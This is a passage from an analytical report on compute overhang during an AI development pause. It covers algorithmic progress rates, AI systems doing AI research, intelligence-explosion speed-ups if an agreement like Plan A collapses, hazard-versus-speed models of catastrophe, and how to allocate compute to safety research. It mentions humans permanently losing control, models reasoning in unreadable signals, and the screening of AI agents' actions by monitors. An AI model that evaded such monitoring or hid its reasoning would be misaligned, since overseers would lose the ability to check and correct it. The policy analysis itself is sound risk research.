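| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgement, with post-training | About 10× | 2 to 50× |
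| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities | 16 to 60× | 2 to 200× (author's overall view) |

Policymakers planning a pause need both kinds of estimate. The catch-up rate affects enforcement. If that rate is 16 times a year, a model that needs 16,000 chips today would need 1,000 chips in a year, and a covert project could hide 1,000 chips much more easily. The frontier rate affects what the leading companies could do with their full clusters on the day the pause ends.

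Using the catch-up rate for the second purpose would exaggerate the overhang, because nobody can distil a capability that no model has yet. It would also be a mistake to assume that catch-up continues at 16 times a year through a long pause. Once followers have trained on the best existing models, they will have to wait for better ones or find efficiency gains of their own.

### Gains that depend on scale

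All of these estimates come from a period when companies were increasing training compute for notable models about fourfold each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the apparent progress in methods came from that increase.

The researchers first trained small language models with and without individual innovations. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient than training an LSTM, the main kind of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the gains partly overlapped.

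The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy target to 29 times at a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute of notable 2023 models gave an advantage of 352 times. A better rule for balancing model size against training data, which also matters more at large scale, contributed a further factor of 3.7. All the progress the team could reconstruct between 2012 and 2023 came to an efficiency gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. These two changes made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

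When a method's advantage grows with scale, researchers can measure algorithmic progress where there isn't any. Suppose a company adopts the transformer in 2017 and trains a larger model every year without changing its methods. Each model has a bigger advantage over an LSTM of the same size than the last one did, so a researcher who compares the models with 2012 methods will report steady algorithmic progress. The same researcher would find no progress if the baseline were the 2017 transformer.

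If the finding is right, a cap on training compute would immediately stop this part of the measured progress, and past rates would overstate how much progress builds up during a pause. Gundlach and colleagues suggest a second effect: researchers may fail to recognise the best methods if they can't test them at scale. A method that helps only modestly in a small experiment, or even makes results worse, might be very valuable in a large run. Some methods from the pause could therefore turn out better than expected when companies get their large clusters back.

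The evidence is thin, though. The team's models had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusion depends on extending the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The study also stops in 2023 and didn't test improvements in data, which may account for most of the recent gains. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and AI-generated material, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone. Work on data could continue during most kinds of pause, so some progress would continue as well.

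### How much compute a discovery takes

Limits on compute would slow research further if discovering methods took a lot of it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it estimates how much computation the original paper's experiments used and how fast the hardware was.

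Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a compute cap. They could have developed about half with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards. The share was also about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing some of these took a lot of hardware for a short time. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

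However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a survey and some small tests by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that the largest past advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Barnett gives every innovation equal weight, so a minor adjustment counts as much as the transformer. He also includes only the experiments in each innovation's first paper, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale.

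An amount of compute that was large when an experiment was first run may be small now. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. Eight H100s could do that in about an hour and a half at full speed, though in practice it might take them a few hours. A rule that would have prevented a discovery as important as the transformer would therefore have to cover a single modern server.

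Barnett found that the computation used to develop new algorithmic innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s, and a cap on computation below that level might slow research noticeably. Such a cap would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

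A pause that stops only the largest training runs would probably let most algorithmic discovery continue but prevent the final tests. When the pause ended, companies would have a stock of promising methods that nobody had tried at full scale. Some would fail, and companies would need time and compute to find out which.

### What happens when compute stops growing

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which compute drives everything. A is the efficiency of methods, and E is experiment compute:

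yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ measures how much extra experiment compute helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve. When experiment compute (E) grows steadily, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A. If training and experiment compute both grow half as fast, the logarithm of the time horizon therefore also grows half as fast.

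They checked one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family uses the same methods at several sizes. On logarithmic axes, time horizon should rise with training compute along a straight line with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and about 95% after a correction for models that hadn't used their compute in the best proportions.

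The fit is good, but it covers only two families, and the line flattens a little at the top. More importantly for a pause, it tests whether training compute raises the time horizon when methods stay the same, but not the assumption that experiment compute drives the discovery of new methods.

The model's forecast assumes that OpenAI's compute follows the company's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. The forecast is mainly illustrative, and it covers a slowdown in compute, which is much milder than a freeze.

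The same equation gives a rough estimate for a freeze. If β is 1 and experiment compute stays constant, A rises by the same amount every year instead of by the same factor. Methods that were improving threefold a year when the pause began would be about 4.3 times better after three years, and methods that were improving sixfold a year would be about 6.4 times better. These results are sensitive to β. If β is 0.5, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows more slowly, and the three-year gains would be about 7 times and 14 times.

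There is also evidence that progress depends on more than compute. In the model, time horizons grow at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, but on Ho and colleagues' broader scale, the rate of frontier progress nearly doubled after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They think frontier models probably beat the earlier trend from late 2024 because of the spread of reasoning models, which was largely an improvement in methods.

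### Would scarcity make researchers more efficient?

Some critics of compute limits expect a cap to speed up the search for efficient methods. When a company's compute doubles every few months, its researchers concentrate on finding good uses for the extra compute and give less attention to efficiency gains that are hard to find. If the company knew its compute would stay the same for years, those gains would be worth pursuing, and some might also work at large scale. When the pause ended, the company would have better methods than it would have had without the cap.

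Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon failures earlier, and that they might turn to innovations that need less compute to develop. His study can't measure these effects because the leading laboratories in his data had plenty of compute.

The main reply is still that companies already look for savings, since a method that halves the compute needed for one model frees the other half for a better one. Very large savings should also take little compute to test, since a researcher could demonstrate them on a small machine. Every leading company may have overlooked such methods, but someone who expects a pause to uncover them should explain why companies haven't already found them.

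A compute cap seems likely to redirect some effort towards improving methods, so they would improve faster than the compute-only model predicts, though probably more slowly than they did while compute was growing. The redirected effort would also favour methods suited to small amounts of compute. These methods would help a covert project more than they would help a large company after the restart, unless they also worked at scale.

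### AI systems that do research

The historical estimates mostly describe research by people. AI systems can add research labour much faster than companies can hire, and the effect on algorithmic progress during a pause depends on whether that labour can make up for missing compute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company replaces labour with compute when their relative prices change. A value above 1 means that labour and compute are substitutes, so researchers can compensate for running fewer experiments, while a value below 1 means that they are complements and a shortage of compute limits what extra researchers can contribute.

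Their first version gave 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second version measured research compute by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model it could run, and gave a value close to zero, which makes them almost perfect complements. The data are too limited to show which version is right, because there were only 27 observations and, for lack of better figures, the authors assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute.

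If the second version is right, a cap on training runs alone could loosen the bottleneck that was supposed to slow research. Near-frontier experiments have come to require more compute because frontier models keep growing. If a pause freezes the size of the largest models but lets research compute grow, companies can run more of these experiments each year.

An intermediate case shows how much is at stake. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour (L) to their model:

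growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

They take λ/β to be about 0.95 and α, the weight of labour, to be about 0.67, based on earlier estimates for OpenAI. If experiment compute is frozen and research labour grows 1.6 times a year, as OpenAI's staff did, the formula gives long-run algorithmic progress of about 1.35 times a year. If AI systems made research labour grow tenfold a year, progress would be about 4.3 times a year, faster than the historical rate of three times a year.

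Tenfold growth in labour would be hard to sustain on a fixed stock of chips. If methods become 4.3 times more efficient, a company can run about 4.3 times as many AI researchers on the same hardware, so labour would grow less than tenfold the next year. Smarter models, or chips diverted from serving customers, could make up the difference for a while.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways that better technology adds research labour. It can let each chip do more research, and it can let AI systems take over tasks that only people could do before. A pause that stops companies from using more capable models blocks most of the second route, but companies can still get more research from each chip by running existing models more efficiently. The paper's model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*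 (2026) includes them, along with shortages of human labour, training compute, data and the compute that runs the AI researchers, any of which could slow progress.

### A three-year pause at fixed compute

Suppose a pause holds physical compute constant for three years while research continues. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3). If efficiency grows sixfold each year, effective compute grows 216-fold.

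These estimates are high if progress depends on growing compute. If a freeze halved the logarithmic rate of progress, three years of research would produce what one and a half years did before, and the gains would be about 5 and 15 times. Nobody has measured how much a freeze would slow research, so the factor of one half is only an illustration, but it gives results close to those of the compute-only model.

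Capability grows much more slowly than effective compute. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, a 27-fold gain in effective compute corresponds roughly to 0.168 × log 27, or about 0.55 units, which is what the most capable models gained in one year. The last column of this table converts the other results in the same way.

| Assumption | Gain in effective compute | Equivalent at the recent pace of progress |
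|---|---|---|
| 3× a year continues | 27× | About 12 months |
| 6× a year continues | 216× | About 20 months |
| 3× a year, logarithmic rate halved | 5× | About 6 months |
| 6× a year, logarithmic rate halved | 15× | About 10 months |
| 3× a year at the start, compute-only model (β = 1) | 4.3× | About 5 months |
| 6× a year at the start, compute-only model (β = 1) | 6.4× | About 7 months |

On these assumptions, after a three-year pause developers could quickly make up between five and twenty of the thirty-six months of progress they had missed. The real uncertainty is much wider than the range in the table, because errors in a yearly rate compound. Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times a year becomes 8 to 125,000 times over three years.

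The calculation may also overestimate the overhang, because it assumes that every method found during the pause works in a large training run and that the gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues found that combined gains fell well short of the product of the individual gains. The overhang could be larger if AI systems take over much of the research, or if more new training data accumulates than past rates already reflect. If chips accumulate as well, their growth multiplies the whole result. Companies may also get more out of existing models during the pause, with better tools or more computing time for each answer, so some of the gain would arrive before the pause ends.

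## Judging whether the build-up makes a restart more dangerous

On the estimates above, developers coming out of a three-year pause could quickly make up between five and twenty months of lost progress. Opponents of pausing argue that such a jump would be more dangerous than the steady progress it replaced. This overhang argument needs four premises:

1. Chips, methods or both keep growing while the pause lasts.
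2. The pause ends suddenly, or someone evades it.
3. Developers can quickly turn the build-up into more capable systems.
4. The same gain in capability is more dangerous when it comes faster.

Even if all four are true, a pause does harm on balance only if the added danger exceeds whatever the pause achieved.

In 2023 Astral Codex Ten applied the overhang argument to the simplest proposal, a six-month halt with no other measures. It weighed the expected jump against the extra time for learning to control AI, but argued that a halt in 2023 would use that time badly because safety researchers do better work when they have advanced models to experiment on. It also reported a common view that companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway. That view doesn't fit very well with the overhang objection, because if companies weren't going to train anything in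 those six months, the halt would achieve little but also create little overhang.

An opponent of pausing in the same debate noted that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. If a government lifted the pause all at once, developers could use all of that increase immediately. The opponent argued that such a jump would be dangerous because engineers make AI safe by noticing faults, trying fixes and checking whether they work. Engineers can also use well-tested systems to help supervise new ones, provided the new ones are only a little more capable. After a big jump, they would have neither the time to find and fix faults nor suitable systems to help with supervision. On this view, nearly all the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals comes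 from such jumps.

### Whether the inputs keep growing

People in the 2023 debate disagreed widely about how much would build up. One calculation for a three-year pause assumed three new generations of graphics cards, each four times better than the last, for a 64-fold gain. It multiplied this by 64 for better methods and by eight for bigger budgets, for a total gain of about 32,000-fold. But if computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the hardware gain over three years is only 2.3-fold.

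The stock of chips can grow much faster than that, because companies also spend more each year. If the stock kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI found it did in 2025, it would grow 27-fold in three years.

Critics of the overhang argument doubt that such growth would continue during a pause. AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, and they might order fewer if they couldn't train larger models. Chip makers would then build fewer factories and spend less on research, investors would put less into data centres, and fewer people would enter the field. The slowest-growing of these inputs would limit anything that relied on several of them.

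Defenders reply that demand would fall much less than this. Companies would still need chips to serve customers with existing models, and chip makers have other customers. Existing commitments would keep hardware research going for a few years, and students would choose other careers only if they expected a long pause.

Both sides can be right about different kinds of pause. If a rule stops only the largest training runs, most of the demand for chips remains, so the first premise is fairly likely to hold. A general halt that leaves chips idle would remove much of that demand.

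### How a pause might end

An overhang does no harm while the pause holds. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, lists several ways a cap on training compute could end suddenly. It could expire or meet a condition for ending written into the law. A government could repeal it because opinion changed or a foreign rival made a frightening advance, or a court could find it illegal. Companies can prepare training runs before an expiry date. A court ruling might surprise them, but it might also leave regulators without a replacement for the cap.

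However, governments rarely remove a whole set of rules at once. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* points out that the coalition that won a temporary ban will probably still exist when the ban is about to expire, while the industry that opposes it may have less money and influence. When a ban ends, rules stricter than those before the ban often replace it. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar the next year replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974.

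This is reassuring about a law with broad support, but less so about an agreement between rivals, which can collapse as soon as one believes the other is cheating. The overhang makes a collapse more likely, because as chips and unused methods accumulate, each country gains more by breaking the agreement first and has more reason to fear that the other will.

### How quickly developers could use what had built up

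To judge whether developers would resume at the old rate after a pause or catch up fully, AI Impacts suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of compute. If it would have been only slightly weaker, progress depends mainly on compute, and a company with a much bigger cluster can jump ahead. If it would have been far weaker, the company also needs methods, data and experience that it would not have had in 2018.

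A developer restarting after a pause would be better placed than one in 2018, because most kinds of pause let research on methods and data continue. It would lack experience with training runs of intermediate size, such as one of 10²⁷ operations before one of 10²⁸. AI Impacts doesn't know how valuable that experience is.

Some of the build-up would be useful on the first day of a restart, without any new training run. A reader of the same post guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but needed only about eight to run. If so, the chips used to train it could run more than a thousand copies. When copies can do AI research, a company with more chips can run more of them as researchers.

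Critics also argue that the time safety researchers lose depends on how quickly developers can use up the overhang. Suppose that without a pause it would take two years to get from the first really worrying models to superhuman ones. If developers would also need two years to use up the overhang, safety researchers would lose none of that time. They would lose much of it only if developers could use up the overhang within months. In 2023 critics thought this unlikely, because building data centres, testing methods and training staff all take a while. It seems more plausible now, because AI systems do some of the research.

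The speed of the restart therefore depends as much on how long companies take to catch up as on how much progress they have to make up. If they make up five to twenty months of progress over one year, while also making the usual twelve months of progress, they advance 1.4 to 2.7 times as fast as normal. If they catch up in three months, they advance 2.7 to 7.7 times as fast as normal.

### Whether other technologies caught up after a pause

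History might show how often this happens, but AI Impacts found no good examples when it searched several hundred graphs and considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed. The graphs came from a database with 135 entries on the cost and output of various technologies, and from 21 case studies in AI Impacts' own work on sudden progress. It was looking for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had to cause the pause, and better inputs had to drive the recovery.

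The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because the Second World War turned industry to other purposes, and it didn't really resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose extremely fast for two years but stopped a little short of the old trend. Very little money goes into land speed records. If more had been at stake, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and the jump would have been smaller.

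The graph that looked most like an overhang showed the capacity of optical cables, which levelled off and then rose quickly back to its trend. It levelled off because engineers needed three separate changes to make the next generation of cables work, whereas most generations had needed one. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed at times, until physicists found new designs. AI Impacts excluded both cases because no outside event had caused the pause. The cable case may still be relevant to algorithmic overhang, since progress was unusually fast when several improvements came into use together.

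Prohibition looked like a promising case because the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. However, AI Impacts couldn't find comparable prices from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, but many other things affect how much people drink.

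For nuclear power, the evidence is people's expectations. The cost of building American reactors fell in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules pushed it up. Advocates of looser rules say costs could fall tenfold, to 1960s levels. If they expected full catch-up, they would extend the old trend to the present and predict reactors a million times cheaper than today's. Nobody predicts that, though the trend would probably have ended long ago anyway.

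The search covered several hundred graphs, but very few of the technologies in them went through a pause that was imposed from outside and later ended completely. The search found that overhangs are rare, perhaps mainly because such pauses are rare. AI Impacts concluded that a hardware overhang is plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

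One of its reasons was that new technologies depend on hype. A ban would drive away investors and skilled people, and the skilled people would take longer to come back. This matters less if companies can sell existing models throughout the pause.

A more basic objection, raised by a reader, is that the history of other technologies may be a poor guide to AI. Most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so a better or cheaper input doesn't produce a jump. AI may be limited mainly by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses the most advanced models. The evidence that compute is the main limit is mixed, as the disagreements about research compute in the last section show.

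### How fast AI could accelerate if Plan A failed

Plan A deliberately makes the first premise true by restraining software while letting compute grow. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out the plan, has the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, estimates what would happen if the agreement broke down partway through. Forethought is worried about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next. The more chips there are when it starts, the faster it could go.

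The calculation starts with Plan A's own figures, in which compute at first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. From 2030 to 2033, that adds 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly a hundredfold increase. Growth continues at that rate for another year, then slows to between 0.1 and 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. Assuming 0.2 for the last six years, compute grows by another 1.9 orders of magnitude from 2033 to 2040, again roughly a hundredfold. By 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030.

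Forethought then uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes the acceleration about five times faster:

speed-up = 5^(orders of magnitude of compute added)

Each order of magnitude makes the process five times faster, so two make it 25 times faster in 2033, and four make it 625 times faster in 2040, which Forethought rounds to 600. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about fifteen days in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

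These results depend heavily on the fivefold estimate, which implies that research speed grows as compute to the power 0.7. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI, assumes that speed grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute gives a speed-up of 10, and 10,000 times gives 100. Both exponents are assumptions, and nobody has measured the true one.

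Compute growth also matters, but less. The fivefold rule would give a speed-up of about 240 by 2040 if compute grew by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year in the last six years, and about 1,600 if it grew by 0.3.

A different objection is that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If researchers have to wait a week to find out whether something worked, more chips won't shorten the week. Suppose a fraction q of the original year consists of such waiting, and everything else goes s times faster. Then:

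overall speed-up = 1 / (q + (1 − q)/s)

However large s becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/q. If a tenth of the year is fixed, the limit is ten.

| Assumption | Duration in 2033 | Duration in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Five times faster per tenfold compute | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Speed grows with the square root of compute | 37 days | 4 days |
| Five times faster, a tenth of the year fixed | 50 days | 37 days |
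| Square root, a tenth of the year fixed | 69 days | 40 days |

The tenth is only an illustration. AI researchers might avoid some of the waiting by running more trials at once or by finding a substitute for a slow test. But to compress a year into a day, they would have to get around nearly every delay almost immediately. If some delays remain, the extra chips that accumulate between 2033 and 2040 make much less difference than Forethought's figures suggest. An acceleration that took 37 days would still leave people very little time to notice and fix a problem.

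The calculation also leaves out the gains from banned algorithms. Under Plan A, an international body decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the banned ones at once. If those algorithms let each chip do ten times as much research, then under the fivefold rule the speed-up would rise from 25 to 125 in 2033, and from 625 to about 3,100 in 2040.

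More companies and countries would also have the compute and methods to start such an acceleration, so more of them could break the agreement.

How much this should count against Plan A depends on what would have happened without it. In one extreme case Forethought considers, an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, so making it a hundred times faster can add at most one percentage point to the risk. In the other, the risk is only 10% because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and Plan A could make it much higher by removing the shortage. Overhang is therefore a stronger objection for people who are fairly optimistic about AI than for those who expect disaster. Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A, although it leans towards letting software advance before hardware.

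### When speed itself adds danger

A faster restart may be more dangerous in each month, but it is also shorter, so there are fewer months in which something can go wrong. Whether it is more dangerous overall depends on how steeply the monthly danger rises with speed.

Let v be the speed of progress, measured in units of capability gained per month. The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Suppose it rises as speed to the power n:

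monthly hazard = c × vⁿ

where c is a constant. To gain a fixed amount of capability, G, developers need G/v months. Adding up the hazard over those months gives:

total hazard = c × vⁿ × (G/v) = c × G × vⁿ⁻¹

The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−total hazard). If n is 2, doubling the speed makes each month four times as dangerous but halves the number of months, so the total hazard doubles. If n is 1, the two effects cancel out, and if n is less than 1, going faster reduces the total hazard.

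The following example applies this to a stretch of progress that would carry a total hazard of 0.1, or a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, at normal speed.

| Power n | Chance at 10 times the speed | Chance at 25 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 39% |
| 2 | 63% | 92% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, obtained the same threshold in a model of technology in general. They distinguish state risk, which comes from having dangerous technology around, from transition risk, which comes from introducing new technology. Pure state risk corresponds to n = 0, where getting through a dangerous period sooner is better. When n is 1, introducing new technologies is like playing Russian roulette, in that the total risk depends on how many times you pull the trigger, not how fast.

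AI Impacts asked, without answering, how much better it is to make two years' worth of progress over two years than to make none for a while and then jump. The formula also helps answer this question. Suppose developers stop for eighteen months and then make two years of progress in six months, at four times the normal speed. Leaving state risk aside, the total hazard is the same as for steady progress if n is 1, twice as high if n is 1.5 and four times as high if n is 2.

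Both kinds of risk are present, so going too slowly can also be dangerous. Suppose the monthly hazard is a + b × v², where v is the speed of capability growth, a is state risk and b × v² is transition risk. The total hazard per unit of capability is then a/v + b × v, which is lowest when v is the square root of a/b. If a and b are both 0.01, the safest speed is 1 and the hazard per unit is 0.02. At 25 times that speed, the hazard per unit is about 0.25.

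A later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, uses this to argue against pausing, claiming that a freeze guarantees an eventual catastrophe. That is true of a permanent freeze if state risk is constant, but a temporary pause adds only a limited amount of risk. At a state risk of 0.1% a month, for example, a two-year pause adds a 2.4% chance of catastrophe. 2PM also quotes a passage from the paper stating that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, which here means that n is greater than 1.

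Nobody has measured n for AI. One reason to think it is above 1 is that people need time to find faults. If they take two months to discover a serious flaw and a new generation of models arrives every four months, they can fix the flaw before the next generation. If a new generation arrives every two weeks, the flawed model may have helped to build four generations of successors by then. A company that gets a hundred times as many chips doesn't get a hundred times as many experienced people to check the results, although AI systems might do some of the checking.

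On the other hand, some safety measures work for many developments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects against every biological experiment under way at the time. Each laboratory, by contrast, needs its own safety equipment.

Governments may also become more cautious when the danger grows. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, if policy is optimal and has already begun to restrict dangerous technology, the threshold for n rises from 1 to:

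1 + β/(γ − 1)

Here β measures how strongly restrictions reduce the hazard, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If both are 2, acceleration lowers risk unless n is above 3. But this assumes that governments respond well and in time, which would be unwise to rely on in a fifteen-day restart. The paper also warns that bad policy could overturn its result.

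### A case in which the overhang makes a pause safer

Gan applies this reasoning to a pause during which compute keeps growing. In his scenario, an AI company takes eighteen months to get from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every intellectual task, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control along the way. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Half of the hazard comes from operating the current model and half from advancing to stronger ones. The second half is proportional to speed, so n is 1 for that half.

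The company pauses for the first twelve months, and Gan assumes that nobody learns anything about safety during the pause. Its compute doubles every six months, whether or not it is training anything, so it has four times as much when it restarts. Since speed grows with the square root of compute, it starts out twice as fast as it would have without the pause. This advantage shrinks to about 1.35 times by the end. Gan's equations imply that the company finishes about 23 months after the beginning, so it makes up about seven of the twelve months it lost.

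Waiting adds only 0.028 to the total hazard, because the early model isn't very dangerous. The faster climb afterwards subtracts 0.201, because the company spends less time with each of the more dangerous models. The total hazard therefore falls by 0.173 and the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. If compute had not grown during the pause, pausing would only have added risk. A pause that begins later than about month 12.8 raises the risk in this scenario, because the company spends the pause with a more dangerous model.

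In this case, the overhang is what makes the pause worthwhile. But Gan notes that this result depends on the hazard from each advance being proportional to speed, and that if the hazard rose faster than that, catching up could add risk. Suppose this part of the hazard grows with the square of speed and matches Gan's figures when there is no pause. The faster climb then adds about 0.29 to the total hazard, and the pause raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 78%, instead of lowering it to about 70%. The pause would break even if this part of the hazard grew with speed to the power of about 1.6.

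The assumption that nobody learns anything is too pessimistic for most pauses, since learning about safety is the main reason to pause. Elsewhere in the paper, Gan estimates that each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. He chose this figure to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that government risk limits would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. At that rate, twelve months of research would divide later hazard by 2.8. This would offset the added hazard of restarting at up to 2.8 times the normal speed if n is 2, or about 8 times if n is 1.5.

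By the same arithmetic, offsetting Forethought's 25-fold speed-up would take about 37 months of safety research if n is 2, which is roughly how long Plan A would have been in force by 2033. Offsetting the 625-fold speed-up of 2040 would take about 75 months, and the plan would have lasted 120 months by that year. These figures suggest that safety research during a long pause could more than offset the overhang, but only if each month of research kept removing the same share of the hazard for years. That is a strong assumption, especially if researchers have to work on models far weaker than those that would follow the restart.

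## Dividing compute between safety and capabilities research

The protection a pause provides depends on how quickly safety research advances during it. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause harm and capabilities research makes them more powerful, but both use the same chips. Plan A calls for the stock of chips to grow during the slowdown, and it would grow under many other kinds of pause too, so someone has to decide how to allocate the new chips. The extra compute reduces risk only if safety research gets enough of it or uses it better than capabilities research does.

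### Three uses for extra compute

With more compute, safety researchers could run more experiments, such as training one model in ten different ways to test which version is least likely to deceive its users. The AI Futures Project notes that some lines of safety research need a lot of compute. Others need hardly any. A researcher working out a theory or reading records of what a model did is more likely to lack time or ideas than chips.

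Companies could also run more AI systems as safety researchers without recruiting or training anyone, but they could just as easily use them for capabilities research.

Companies could instead accept a safety tax, which is the extra compute, money or time it takes to reach a given capability by a safer method. The usual example is readable reasoning. Suppose a company can reach a certain capability with 10,000 chips by training a model that reasons in signals nobody can read, or with 30,000 chips by training a larger model that reasons in ordinary text. The safety tax is then a factor of three. If the company starts a pause with 10,000 chips and triples them, it can train the readable model and match the capability it could have reached at the start with the unreadable one. It could do the same without more chips if better methods made training three times as efficient.

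A larger model also uses more compute after training, every time it answers a question. Monitoring uses compute continuously too. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that the company screened each of their actions before the agents carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000.

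Accepting a safety tax also leaves an overhang. The company in the example still knows how to train the unreadable model. If the pause collapses and the company goes back to that method, its next training run will have three times the effective compute, on top of whatever other overhang has built up. A company would also be reluctant to accept a large tax if its competitors didn't. The AI Futures Project thinks that a government limit on how much risk each company may create would give companies a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient.

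### Which research responds more strongly to compute

Suppose that capabilities research and safety research each keep a fixed share of a company's compute, and that their speeds depend on the amount they get:

speed of capabilities research ∝ computeᵃ

speed of safety research ∝ computeᵇ

If the company multiplies its total compute by g, capabilities research goes gᵃ times as fast and safety research gᵇ times as fast. The risk depends on how much people have learned about safety by the time each new level of capability arrives, and this changes by a factor of:

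gᵇ⁻ᵃ

If b is larger than a, added compute lets developers reach each level knowing more about safety than they otherwise would. If a is larger, they reach each level sooner and know less about safety when they do. If a and b are equal, they know as much about safety at each level as they would have without the added compute, but everyone else has less time to prepare.

This condition applies only while the shares of compute stay fixed, and a rule can change them. A company might have 100 units of compute, with 50 going to capabilities research, 5 to safety research and 45 to customers. If its compute doubles while a regulator holds capabilities research at 50 units and customers stay at 45, safety research can have the remaining 105 units, 21 times what it had before. The added compute does not speed up capabilities research, so it helps safety as long as safety researchers can do anything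 useful with it.

### The assumptions in Gan's model

To build his economic model, Gan had to choose values for these responses. In his equation for capabilities, K is the company's total compute and x is the share that goes to capabilities research:

speed of capability growth = φ × (x × K)^½

φ is how productive a model is as a researcher, and it rises tenfold from the start of his scenario to the end.

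His equation for safety uses s, the share of compute that goes to safety research:

safety learning per month = 0.086 × [½ + ½ × (s / 0.05)^½]

Half of the learning at the usual 5% share continues without any dedicated compute, for example because the company learns from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If S is the total learned so far, the hazard is:

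hazard = (hazard with no safety knowledge) × e^(−S)

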